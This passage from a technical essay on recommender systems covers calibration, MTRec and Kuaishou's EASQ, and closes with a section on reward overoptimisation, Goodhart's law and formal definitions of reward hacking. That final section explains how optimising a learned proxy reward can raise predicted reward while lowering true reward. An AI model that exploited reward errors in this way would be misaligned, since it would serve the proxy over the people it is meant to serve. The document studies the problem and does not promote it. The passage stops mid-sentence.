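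Ranking measures such as AUC do not detect poor calibration, because they depend only on the order of the predictions. Halving every prediction would ruin calibration but leave AUC unchanged. *An Audio-centric Multi-task Learning Framework for Streaming Ads Targeting on Spotify* (2025) makes the same point about a related ranking measure, and lists badly ordered ads, lost revenue and wrong prices among the effects of poor calibration.

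### What breaks downstream

A score that isn't a true probability can work for a feed that only sorts items, but not for an advertising auction. *MCNet* (2025) explains that platforms that charge per click rank ads by expected revenue per thousand views, which is click probability × bid × 1,000.

Suppose two ads have the same click probabilities and gaps as the headline and the recipe. Ad A bids $1.00 per click, and Ad B bids $1.10. The winner pays the lowest price per click that would still have won.

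| | Ad A | Ad B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected revenue with true probabilities | $300 | $275 |
| Expected revenue with the combined loss | $261 | $320 |

With true probabilities, Ad A wins and its advertiser pays about $0.92 per click, so the platform earns $275 per thousand views. With the combined loss, Ad B wins and its advertiser pays about $0.90 per click. The model predicts 291 clicks per thousand views, but the ad gets only 250, and the platform earns $224. A platform might accept lower revenue in return for a more satisfying ad, but here it would not know how much revenue it was giving up.

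Advertisers can also gain by bidding dishonestly when the click probabilities are wrong. *Truthful by Omission* (2026), a paper on auctions for ads in language models' answers, gives an example in which two ads each have a true click probability of 0.8, but the auction uses 0.5. An advertiser who values a click at $1.50 expects to gain about $0.37 from an honest bid and $0.40 from a bid of $3. The paper also proves that the possible gain from misreporting shrinks as the probabilities become more accurate.

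Better calibration can substantially affect a live auction. In *Lost in the Funnel*, Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied scores at Microsoft Ads that predict whether an ad is relevant to a search. The scores were well calibrated when the model produced them, but overstated relevance by 7 to 8 percentage points by the time the ads reached the auction. The researchers ran a 20-day A/B test in which they corrected the scores just before the auction. In the two regions tested, ad coverage fell by 3.1% and 9.2%, click rates rose by 1.0% and 2.0%, and the rate at which people quickly backed out of an ad fell by 1.2% and 2.4%. Revenue did not change significantly. The errors came from filtering, not from an alignment loss, but both affect the auction by distorting the scores it relies on.

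Besides using these probabilities in auctions, platforms need them to decide where to place ads among ordinary results (*MLPlatt*, 2026). Zhang, Liu and colleagues report that Kuaishou also estimates a video's quality from the predicted chance that someone will properly watch it.

### Keeping a separate click prediction

Correcting the combined score afterwards won't fully solve the problem. Spotify's method rescales every prediction by a single number, and Microsoft's fits a curve that preserves the order of the scores. Zhang and colleagues use a more flexible curve that varies with the user and the situation, but they leave out item information so that the order within a list stays the same. None of these methods can turn 0.261 and 0.291 back into 0.30 and 0.25, because that would reverse the order. At best, they could give both items about 0.275.

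A separate output head avoids this. The network's main layers feed two heads. One is trained on the click loss alone, and the platform uses it wherever it needs a true probability. The other is trained on the combined loss and ranks the feed. Because both heads share the main layers, the alignment loss could still affect the click head indirectly. Stopping the ranking head's gradient before it reaches those layers would prevent this, but then the ranking head, like Google's satisfaction head, couldn't shape the features it uses.

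Results from Kuaishou's video search suggest that using separate heads for the click loss and a ranking loss can work well. Zhang and colleagues compared several ways to combine the two losses. A model trained on the click loss alone had a calibration ratio of 1.018 and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.0047. With separate heads, the figures were 1.021 and 0.0052, so calibration was only slightly worse. Methods that applied both losses to one output had ECEs from 0.0044 to 0.0126.

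Those ranking losses also used click data, so they favoured putting the same items at the top as the click loss did. *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (Bai, Jagerman and colleagues, 2022) shows that the two kinds of loss can still pull scores towards different values. Its solution, which YouTube Search uses, is a ranking loss that is minimized at the true click probabilities. An alignment loss can't be redesigned this way, because its purpose is to move the ranking away from those probabilities.

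The click head's calibration also needs checking after any filtering. Somani and colleagues show that even a perfectly calibrated score can become miscalibrated when a later stage selects items using information the score doesn't include. Filtering by predicted satisfaction could make the click head miscalibrated in this way.

A simpler option is to leave the click model alone and add κΔ to its log-odds when ranking. In the earlier example, this gives 0.260 and 0.289, almost the same as the combined loss. The platform keeps its click probabilities and can change κ at any time without retraining. But this option needs a satisfaction score for every candidate at every visit. That is a particular problem for MTRec, because its reward depends on what the user sees next, which isn't yet known at ranking time. Training with the alignment loss lets the ranker learn the typical gap from past records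 instead.

### MTRec on Amazon reviews

The MTRec paper adds the alignment loss to eight existing recommendation models and tests them on Amazon reviews of books and electronics. The two measures are AUC and normalised capped importance sampling (NCIS), which is used to estimate how a model would perform online. Each cell shows the result without MTRec and then with it.

| Model | Electronics AUC | Electronics NCIS | Books AUC | Books NCIS |
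|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide&Deep | 0.829 → 0.835 | 0.67 → 0.91 | 0.861 → 0.866 | 2.10 → 3.20 |
| PNN | 0.840 → 0.854 | 0.66 → 0.95 | 0.860 → 0.868 | 2.33 → 3.50 |
| DeepFM | 0.842 → 0.847 | 0.70 → 0.90 | 0.863 → 0.874 | 2.31 → 3.79 |
| SASRec | 0.833 → 0.833 | 0.82 → 0.88 | 0.868 → 0.880 | 3.18 → 3.46 |
| DIN | 0.852 → 0.854 | 0.60 → 0.87 | 0.865 → 0.873 | 2.13 → 3.22 |
| DIEN | 0.845 → 0.847 | 0.78 → 0.93 | 0.869 → 0.876 | 2.27 → 3.12 |
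| LinRec | 0.858 → 0.859 | 0.81 → 0.98 | 0.875 → 0.879 | 2.47 → 3.79 |
| SIGMA | 0.858 → 0.860 | 0.79 → 0.96 | 0.876 → 0.881 | 2.40 → 3.80 |

Both measures improved for every model on both datasets. The AUC gains were small, averaging 0.004 for electronics and 0.007 for books, while NCIS rose by 7% to 64%. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these figures, but such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be chance.

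The models predict whether a user wrote a review of an item. A one-star review counts the same as a five-star one, so a higher AUC means the model is better at predicting which users review which items.

The increase in AUC is also surprising. Ranking items by their true probability of a review gives the highest possible AUC, so a term that shifted a well-trained ranker towards satisfaction should lower it. If clicks were the label, swapping the clickbait headline and the recipe would reduce AUC from 53% to 47%. The gains therefore suggest that the alignment loss helped the models predict reviews, perhaps by acting as a second estimate of the same probability.

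NCIS has a different problem. In the paper's version, each user's history gets a weight wᵢ, which is the product of the model's own predictions for the items in it. The score is the weighted average length of the histories:

NCIS = Σ wᵢLᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Importance sampling normally compares how likely the new and old systems are to produce a record, but this formula uses only the new model's probabilities, so a model can raise its score by predicting higher ones. Suppose one user has a history of 2 items and another has 10. Ignoring the cap on the weights, a model that predicts 0.5 for everything scores 2.03, and one that predicts 0.9 for everything scores 4.41, although neither model distinguishes between items.

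The alignment loss raises predictions for items with a positive gap. Users reviewed the items in these histories, so many of the gaps are probably positive, and the higher predictions alone could raise NCIS. The researchers subtract an untrained model's score to remove the effect of random starting parameters, but this doesn't correct for higher predictions after training.

Amazon reviews include star ratings, so the same data could support a more relevant test. The researchers could check whether adding the alignment loss makes a model more likely to rank a user's later five-star items above their one-star items.

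### The shopping simulator

The researchers also tested MTRec on recommenders that use reinforcement learning, in a simulated version of the shopping site Taobao. These recommenders have no click loss, so the method adds the inferred satisfaction to the reward:

reward = simulator's reward + κ · r

with κ = 0.2. The measure was the share of recommended items that the simulated users clicked. It rose from 0.54 to 0.68 with one standard algorithm, PPO, and from 0.71 to 0.91 with another, SAC.

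Simulated users have no satisfaction to measure, so the experiment shows only that the extra reward produced more clicks. The researchers inferred that reward from 100,000 recorded sessions in which users had clicked more than half of the items on average. The gain could come from information in those sessions about what leads to more clicks, which the ordinary versions of PPO and SAC didn't have. A fairer comparison would let those versions learn from the same sessions in another way, such as through a bonus based on an ordinary click model.

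### The live test

The strongest practical evidence comes from a seven-day A/B test on a short-video platform with tens of millions of daily users. The researchers added the alignment loss to the existing ranker, which had learned from click labels alone, and average viewing time rose by about 7%.

This is a large effect for a mature platform, although the paper doesn't report a confidence interval, group sizes or the value of κ. It is also better evidence than another increase in clicks, because if the alignment loss had moved misleading videos down the feed, people would have left fewer videos after a few seconds and viewing time would have risen.

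But viewing time is still a measure of engagement, and it also rises if the ranker favours longer videos or ones that people find hard to stop watching. A week is too short to tell these explanations apart, and Facebook's clickbait experiment showed that early gains in engagement can later reverse. The test also doesn't show that the inferred reward caused the gain, because adding an auxiliary loss that predicts watch time to a click-only ranker might have worked just as well.

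MTRec isn't unusual in relying on behaviour as a proxy for satisfaction. Li and colleagues observe that most methods for modelling satisfaction still do. A more informative live test would add a third group whose ranker also learns from watch time, and would ask a random sample of users in every group whether they were satisfied with what they saw.

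## Training on rare survey answers alongside abundant clicks

MTRec uses no survey answers, while Google and Meta train a satisfaction model on them and then use its predictions. Kuaishou has tried training one ranker on survey answers and behaviour at the same time. Li and colleagues call this system EASQ (End-to-End Alignment of user Satisfaction via Questionnaire). Its main difficulty is that Kuaishou records more than 10,000 views for every survey answer.

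### How behaviour drowns out survey answers

Suppose a ranker has a single output, F, and learns from both kinds of label with the cross-entropy loss. For a certain video, 60% of viewers watch to the end but only 20% are satisfied. With one survey answer per 10,000 views, the total gradient with respect to the ranker's score is on average

10,000 · (F − 0.6) + 1 · (F − 0.2)

This is zero at F = 0.59996. Without the survey it would be zero at 0.6, so the answer changes almost nothing.

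Multiplying the survey loss by 10,000 would bring F down to 0.4 on average, but one answer would then count as much as 10,000 views. The two losses would balance at 0.8 if that answer were "satisfied" and at 0.3 if it were "dissatisfied".

Giving the survey its own output solves only part of the problem, because both gradients still update the layers that the two outputs share. If the ranker trains on batches of 1,000 views, about nine in ten batches contain no survey answer. Rescaling the gradients, as He and colleagues do in MetaBalance, would let a single answer change the shared layers as much as the 1,000 views in its batch.

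Reserving part of the network for the rare task may not be enough either. *HoME* (Wang, Cao and Fu, 2024) describes another Kuaishou model, which predicts dozens of behaviours. All tasks share some of its small networks, called experts, while others belong to one task. Tasks with little data tended to use the shared experts instead of their own, probably because the common tasks had trained the shared ones better.

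### Separate parameters for the survey

*An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces EMER, a ranker developed to replace Kuaishou's hand-written ranking formula. EMER compares about 500 candidates with one another and gives each a score. EASQ builds on EMER by adding two sets of parameters that learn only from the survey.

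The first is a *low-rank adapter* (LoRA), a small addition to an existing layer. If the layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, the adapter multiplies x by BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, W contains 262,144 numbers. A rank-8 adapter contains 8,192, about 3% as many, so it needs far less data to train.

EASQ then forms two inputs for the upper layers, where "stop" marks a stopped gradient:

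- main input = Wx + stop(BAx)
- survey input = stop(Wx) + BAx

The behavioural loss can therefore change W but not the adapter, and the survey loss can change the adapter but not W. Google's satisfaction head also has a stopped gradient, but it has no adapter, so training the head can't change its input.

The separation is only partial. Both inputs have the same value, (W + BA)x, and differ only in which part learns. The stopped gradients prevent the behavioural loss from changing the adapter's weights, but if the adapter shifts this sum in a way that makes behaviour harder to predict, the behavioural loss can still shift W in the opposite direction and cancel the change. The adapter can therefore have a lasting influence mainly where its changes have little effect on the behavioural loss.

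Above this layer, each input goes to its own group of experts, so the survey task shares no experts with the main task. A router sets how much each expert contributes and can switch any number of them off. The main experts produce the score ŷ, which ranks the feed. The survey experts, which form EASQ's satisfaction head, produce a satisfaction score ŝ. Li and colleagues found that the survey task works best with fewer experts than the main task, probably because there are too few survey answers to train many.

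### Learning from pairs

EASQ learns from pairs of videos. For a pair in which behaviour favours video i over video j, the loss is

L_main = −ln σ(ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ), where σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵃ)

In EMER, a video that the user liked and shared is preferred to one that they only liked, which is preferred to one with no positive reaction. If the preferred video's score is 0.5 higher, the loss is 0.47, and a larger gap reduces it.

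The survey loss has the same form:

L_satis = −ln σ(ŝᵢ − ŝⱼ)

Here video i received a better survey answer than video j. Li and colleagues don't specify whether both answers come from the same user. Pairs from the same user must be rare, because most users answer so few surveys. At TikTok, Yu and colleagues had so few users with several answers that they couldn't measure how well their survey model ranks videos for each person. They used reports, dislikes and positive reactions instead.

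If EASQ compares answers from different users, the head can rank many pairs correctly just by learning that some users rate more generously than others, and this doesn't improve anyone's feed. Comparing a "satisfied" video with unrated candidates from the same visit would avoid this, but it would reintroduce engagement into the signal, because Kuaishou only asks about videos that people have watched for a while. Anyone reproducing EASQ has to decide which comparisons to use before training.

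### Direct preference optimisation

A third loss carries the survey preferences into the main score. It adapts *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a method for training language models on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. DPO starts from a reinforcement-learning goal:

maximise average reward − β · (distance from a reference model)

The reference is usually a frozen copy of the model before this stage of training, and β sets how strongly the goal penalises moving away from it. The best policy π for this goal satisfies

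reward(x) = β · ln( π(x) / π_ref(x) ) + constant

The constant cancels when comparing two items, so the model can learn from pairs directly, without a separate reward model:

L_DPO = −ln σ( β · [ ln( π(x⁺) / π_ref(x⁺) ) − ln( π(x⁻) / π_ref(x⁻) ) ] )

Here x⁺ is the preferred item and x⁻ is the rejected one. Recommenders built on language models already use this loss. *DynamicPO* (2026) describes the standard version, which has a fixed reference. According to *SPRec* (2024), the loss suits recommendation because it learns from both liked and disliked items. *Mult-DPO* (2026) argues that separate pairs represent user feedback poorly, because users usually give feedback on several items at once. This is less of a problem for surveys, where even two answers from one person are unusual.

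Li and colleagues replace the frozen reference with the satisfaction head, which keeps learning. They argue that a frozen model soon becomes outdated on a platform that trains continuously. The preference loss updates only the main model, which the behavioural loss also updates. Only the survey loss updates the adapter and the satisfaction experts.

| Part of the network | Behavioural loss | Survey loss | Preference loss |
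|---|---|---|---|
| Main layers and experts | yes | no | yes |
| Adapter | no | yes | no |
| Satisfaction experts | no | yes | no |

The total loss is L_main + λ₁ · L_satis + λ₂ · L_DPO. The weight λ₂ plays the same role as κ in the alignment loss. The survey preferences again compete with behaviour in the main layers.

### What the satisfaction head contributes

Let Δ_main be the main model's gap between the preferred and the rejected video, measured in log-probability, and Δ_head the satisfaction head's gap. With the usual conversion from scores to probabilities, these equal the differences in ŷ and ŝ. The preference loss then becomes

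L_DPO = −ln σ( β · (Δ_main − Δ_head) )

The head's gap therefore acts as a margin that the main model's gap must exceed. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) gives a general form of such losses, which subtract a margin from the difference in rewards. In *AlphaDPO*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that a reference should help distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones, and show that the gap of an ordinary frozen reference varies almost at random. EASQ's head should distinguish them better, since it trains on survey preferences.

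The size of the effect depends on β. The preference loss pushes the main gap up with a force of β times the weight

σ( β · (Δ_head − Δ_main) )

Li and colleagues set β to 0.1. The table shows the weight when the main model's gap is 0.5.

| Head's gap | Weight with β = 0.1 | Weight with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

With β = 0.1, the loss pushes only about 10% harder when the head scores the right video well above the wrong one than when it scores them equally. The push is barely weaker when the head scores the wrong video higher. The loss therefore behaves almost like an ordinary pairwise loss on the survey answers with a small constant force of about 0.05 per pair, compared with 0.38 for the behavioural loss on a pair with the same gap.

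Li and colleagues set β to 0.1 because it is common practice, but that practice comes from language models, where the log-probability of an answer adds up over hundreds of words and gaps can be large. The best value varies even among language models. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) found in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* that one model did best at 0.01 and another at 0.02, and that the second produced degenerate text at 0.005. A ranker whose gaps are around 1 would need a much larger β for the head to matter.

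Liu and colleagues also show that a model can improve on its reference and still rank many pairs incorrectly. With β = 0.1, one of their models favored the preferred answer more than its reference did in 72% of pairs, but gave that answer the higher probability in only 49.5%. A feed depends on the order of the main scores, so a team should measure that order directly.

### When the anchor moves

In standard DPO, the frozen reference model keeps the model being trained close to its earlier behaviour. EASQ's satisfaction head can't do this because it never represented that behaviour.

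Suppose that in surveys of similar users, the first of two videos wins 73% of the time. The head's own loss settles at a gap of about 1. If the preference loss acted alone, it would settle where 0.1 × (Δ_main − 1) = 1, which gives a main gap of 11. With a frozen reference, the main gap would instead settle at 10 above the earlier model's gap. In EASQ the preference loss uses the survey evidence twice, once in the pair and once in the margin, and its target changes whenever the head's gap changes. Only the behavioural loss and a modest λ₂ keep the main model from reaching a gap of 11.

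Research on language models has found mixed results from updating the reference model during training. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, updated the reference during training and found less over-optimisation, the decline in quality that can follow when a model moves too far from its reference. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, used each round's model as the reference for the next and reversed 10% of the preference labels. Results peaked in the second round and fell in the third, which they attribute to mistakes carried over through the reference.

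In both studies the reference is an earlier version of the model, so neither result applies directly to EASQ. The problem Fu and Xue describe could still arise, because the head learns from the same noisy answers as the preference loss. If satisfied users answer more often, the pairs and the margin will be biased in the same way. With β = 0.1, the head can have only a small effect, whether harmful or helpful.

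### The offline comparison

Li and colleagues compared EASQ with three alternatives rebuilt on EMER: a version that learns directly from the survey, a version of Google's satisfaction head, and SAQRec, which fills in missing survey answers with predictions. They tested how high each system ranks videos that users had called satisfying. *Hit ratio at 1* is how often such a video comes first. *Mean reciprocal rank* is the average of one divided by the position of the first such video.

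| System | Hit ratio at 1, setting 1 | Hit ratio at 1, setting 2 | Reciprocal rank, setting 1 | Reciprocal rank, setting 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMER with survey | 0.438 | 0.470 | 0.602 | 0.628 |
| Google's head | 0.446 | 0.449 | 0.602 | 0.617 |
| SAQRec | 0.469 | 0.481 | 0.604 | 0.650 |
| EASQ | 0.477 | 0.511 | 0.629 | 0.668 |

EASQ leads on both measures in both settings, but the leads are small and the paper gives no confidence intervals or sample size. In setting 1, all the hit ratios for SAQRec and for EMER with survey supervision match multiples of 1/32 to four decimal places. This is very unlikely to be chance and suggests that the figures come from only 32 lists, or from a typical batch of 32. With 32 lists, moving one video to the top would change the hit ratio by about three points, while EASQ's lead over SAQRec in that setting is less than one point.

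*Uncertainty as Remedy* (Shao, He and colleagues, 2026), a later Kuaishou paper that builds on EASQ, reports a mean reciprocal rank of 0.615 for the original EASQ. This is closer to SAQRec's 0.604 in setting 1 than to the 0.629 in EASQ's own paper, although the data may differ.

Shao and colleagues also compared EASQ's ranking with Kuaishou's predictions of eight behaviours. EASQ's ranking matched the predictions less closely than EMER's did for seven of the eight. The largest drop was for watch time, from 0.667 with EMER to 0.598 with EASQ, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The survey therefore appears to change the ranking and somewhat lower predicted engagement.

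### The ablations

Li and colleagues removed parts of EASQ one at a time. Each removal worsened results, and removing the adapter worsened them most. Without the adapter, the satisfaction head has to use features built to predict behaviour, as Google's head does. This is evidence for giving the survey task a few parameters of its own in the lower layers.

Removing the preference loss also made results worse, and raising λ₂ improved them up to a point, after which they declined. But this experiment can't show whether the satisfaction head is a good reference, because removing the loss removes both the head's margin and the survey pairs' direct influence on the main score. At β = 0.1, nearly all of the loss's effect comes from the pairs. A fairer test would keep the loss and set the margin to zero. If the results stayed the same, a team could drop the live reference and use a plain pairwise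 loss.

### The live test

Offline gains don't always carry over to live use. One version of EMER ranked videos in much closer agreement with predicted likes and shares than the old formula did, but in a live test likes fell by 1.6% and shares by 10.8%. He, Xu and colleagues explain that the model had favoured long videos, which attract more reactions per video but fewer per minute.

Kuaishou tested EASQ against its existing ranker for seven days in two parts of its app, using 5.1% of the main traffic.

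| Measure | Setting 1 | Setting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.929% | +0.531% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.652% | −1.129% |
| Q-rate | +1.601% | +1.692% |
| Watch time | +0.563% | +0.456% |
| Time in the app | +0.401% | +0.344% |
| Shares | +2.177% | +2.052% |
| Seven-day retention | +0.042% | +0.043% |

Every measure improved. The retention gain was between a fifth and a third of what EMER achieved when it replaced the formula, and seven days is a short time to observe retention. Watch time rose even though EASQ follows predicted watch time less closely than EMER does, so training on the survey answers doesn't seem to have reduced engagement in the short run.

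Li and colleagues call the gains on the core measures statistically significant but give no confidence intervals. A rough calculation suggests that the survey changes are large enough to detect. If each group had five million users watching 100 videos a day, it would produce at most 350,000 survey answers in a week. If 60% of those answers were "satisfied", chance alone could produce a difference of about 0.4% in either direction.

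It is harder to tell whether the same kinds of people answered in both groups. The paper defines Q-rate only as the "positive and negative feedback ratio of questionnaires". This could mean the share of surveys that drew either answer. If so, people in the EASQ group answered about 1.6% more often, which alone could explain the improvement. Suppose the control group gives 1,000 answers, including 600 "satisfied" and 300 "dissatisfied". If the new ranker makes nobody happier but prompts 16 more satisfied users to reply, the satisfied share rises by 1.05% and the dissatisfied share falls by 1.6%, in relative terms.

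The numbers fit better if Q-rate is the number of satisfied answers divided by the number of dissatisfied ones. The first two rows of the table would then imply increases of 1.59% and 1.68%, almost exactly the reported figures. In that case, Q-rate would add no information to those rows, and the paper would give only an overall response rate, not one for each test group. Under either reading, the test doesn't rule out a change in who answered. Kuaishou could check for this by publishing response rates for both groups and weighting the answers, as TikTok does.

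### When to train jointly

Joint training suits a platform with a huge number of views and a ranker that already learns continuously. EMER trains on more than ten billion samples a day. If each sample led to one view, Kuaishou could collect up to a million survey answers daily. A platform with ten million daily views and the same response rates would collect fewer than 1,000. It would do better to train a small separate model on top of its existing predictions, as Meta did.

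EASQ needs no second model when it serves recommendations, because the feed uses only the main score. New survey answers also reach the ranker without a separate cycle of training and distillation. Li and colleagues consider this speed a major advantage, but they don't compare EASQ with a separate model that retrains every day. Most new videos won't have any answers by the time such a model retrains, so the benefit of faster updates may be modest.

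A separate model is easier to control. TikTok adds each predicted survey answer to the ranking score with its own weight, so it can drop any of these predictions without retraining the ranker. According to Yu and colleagues, user reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57% after launch. EASQ's preference loss and Google's reward are harder to undo because they change the ranker's own parameters.

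Separate models also make it easier to correct for nonresponse. EASQ's published losses weight every survey pair equally. Inverse propensity weighting would have to weight each pair by the inverse of the chance of getting both answers. If two users each independently answer one survey in 100, their pair would need a weight of 10,000, compared with 100 for a single answer, so a few pairs could dominate the training.

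A head trained on pairs learns to predict which of two videos is more satisfying, but not how likely a user is to be satisfied with either one. A platform that wants a threshold like Google's 0.75, or a cap on the boost for uncertain predictions, needs a model trained to produce calibrated probabilities.

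## How training exploits errors in a learned reward

A satisfaction model that is accurate for most items can still be a poor training signal, because training moves a recommender towards the items with the highest predictions, and overestimates are most common among those.

### Picking the highest prediction

Suppose true satisfaction is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model's prediction for each item is the true value plus an independent error with the same distribution, so the error averages zero for an item picked at random. Suppose the platform instead picks the item with the highest prediction out of 1,000. Predictions have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, and the highest of 1,000 normal values is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The chosen item's prediction therefore averages about 4.6.

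Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of that is real. When both averages are zero, it reduces to

expected true value = prediction × Var(satisfaction) / (Var(satisfaction) + Var(error))

The two variances are equal here, so the winner's true satisfaction averages half of its predicted satisfaction, or about 2.3, and the other half is error. The table shows how both figures change with the number of candidates.

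| Candidates | Winner's prediction | Winner's true satisfaction | True satisfaction of the best item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

Choosing from more options increases both the overestimate and true satisfaction. With errors like these, a platform would get less satisfaction than the model predicts, but optimising harder would never do harm. Gao and colleagues conclude that this kind of noise alone cannot explain true reward falling while predicted reward rises.

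Halving every prediction would make the highest-scoring item's score correct on average, but the same item would still score highest. A model trained on plenty of data learns to make roughly this correction, because its loss penalises predictions more extreme than the evidence supports. But the correction only suits items like those in the training data, and a recommender trained on the predictions will start showing people different items.

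### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) studies rewards with heavy-tailed errors. It explains that when two heavy-tailed values have a large sum, it is usually because one of them is extreme.

Suppose true satisfaction is still normal, but the errors follow a Student's t-distribution with two degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails. The top-scoring item among 1,000 now typically has a prediction of about 27, but its true satisfaction averages only about 0.1. Among a million items, the top prediction is typically about 850, and true satisfaction averages less than 0.01. Picking the higher-scoring of just two items gives a better average, about 0.3, because beyond a certain point, searching through more items mostly finds larger errors.

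A penalty for moving away from the starting policy, like the one behind DPO, doesn't protect against heavy-tailed errors. Such penalties usually measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to each choice. Suppose the starting policy shows an item once in a million recommendations, and the reward model overestimates that item by 10,000 points. Showing it once in a thousand recommendations raises the average learned reward by about 10 points, but the KL divergence is only about 0.006. *Catastrophic Goodhart* calls this an inherent weakness of KL divergence.

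A satisfaction model that outputs a probability can't be wrong by more than 1, so its errors can't have heavy tails. Scores without fixed limits, such as log-odds or MTRec's inferred rewards, lack this protection. Google's reward is only partly protected, because the same error counts for much more on a long video.

### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues use a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant, who distinguish four ways this can happen:

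- *Regressional*: the measure contains noise, so choosing high scores partly means choosing lucky ones, as in the example with 1,000 items.
- *Extremal*: optimisation reaches items unlike those the model learned from. A model trained on two- to ten-minute videos may find that longer explainers satisfy people more, and then give its highest scores to three-hour ones.
- *Causal*: the model relies on a feature that accompanies satisfaction without causing it. If careful creators tend to add subtitles, the model may also reward subtitles on careless videos.
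- *Adversarial*: someone deliberately manipulates the measure, as creators might once they learn what scores well.

More survey answers about short videos would reduce the noise in the model's predictions for those videos, but they wouldn't reveal how people feel about three-hour ones.

### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to optimise a proxy. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

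J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Here J is the average total reward a policy earns. If no such pair exists, training cannot raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

The researchers prove that this guarantee almost never holds when a policy can choose at random with any probabilities. Apart from rewards that treat all policies as equally good, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. A model can fail to meet this condition even if it ranks every item correctly.

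| | True satisfaction | Predicted satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Item A | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Item B | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Item C | 0 | 0 |
| Policy: always B | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Policy: A 60% of the time, C 40% | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Training that moved the recommender from the second policy to the first would raise predicted satisfaction and lower true satisfaction. But if training continued until it found the policy with the highest predicted satisfaction, the recommender would always recommend A, which also gives the highest true satisfaction. A hackable reward therefore doesn't always lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues stress this and call their definition "arguably too strict". They also show that for any finite set of policies that behave differently, some useful unhackable proxies exist. Their theorem rules out a general guarantee of safety, but it doesn't estimate how likely or how large the harm is.

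*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a definition of reward hacking that is easier to apply. It starts from a base policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. For a platform, the base policy is its current recommender, so an A/B test makes the right comparison if the platform has a trustworthy measure of satisfaction.

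### What a reward leaves out

A reward can also fail because it omits something people value, even if it measures everything else perfectly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, illustrate this with a content recommender. The total value is the sum of four things its designers care about: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four values can't total more than 100. The reward covers only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure than well-being.

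The table works through this example with an assumed starting point, and also assumes that no value can fall below zero.

| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the feed has plenty of diversity, so giving some up for more revenue and engagement raises the total value. Later, each further gain is worth less than the diversity and well-being lost to get it. The learned reward rises throughout, so it can't be used to tell when to stop training.

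Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing any fixed reward that leaves out something of value can push total value below any chosen level, under two conditions. The first is that a world pushed far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. The second is that something the reward omits can fall far enough to do serious harm.

Satisfaction surveys about single videos, such as Kuaishou's, are incomplete in this way because the answers contain little information about whether the whole feed has enough variety. Even a model that predicted every answer perfectly would be incomplete in the same way.

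### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured how true reward rises and then falls as optimisation continues. Using people would have required a very large number of ratings, so they used a language model with 6 billion parameters as the source of "true" preferences. It compared pairs of answers to written instructions, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those comparisons. They then optimised against the smaller models using reinforcement learning and best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

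They found that true reward, measured from the starting policy, follows one of two curves:

best-of-n: R = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, d is about 2.4 when n is 1,000 and 3.2 when n is 60,000. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Under the first formula, true reward peaks at d = α / (2β), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. Under the second, the gain is gone at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The researchers fitted the best-of-n formula to data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

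Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak true reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A KL penalty acted much like stopping training earlier, and it didn't improve the true reward at a given KL distance. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in true reward after the peak to the extremal kind of Goodhart's law.

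These experiments used models from the GPT-3 era. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods, which train no separate reward model. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers. EASQ's preference loss is a form of DPO, so the lack of a separate reward model doesn't protect it from overoptimisation.

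Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, added the amount of training data to the picture. In their theoretical model, the gain in true reward can't exceed

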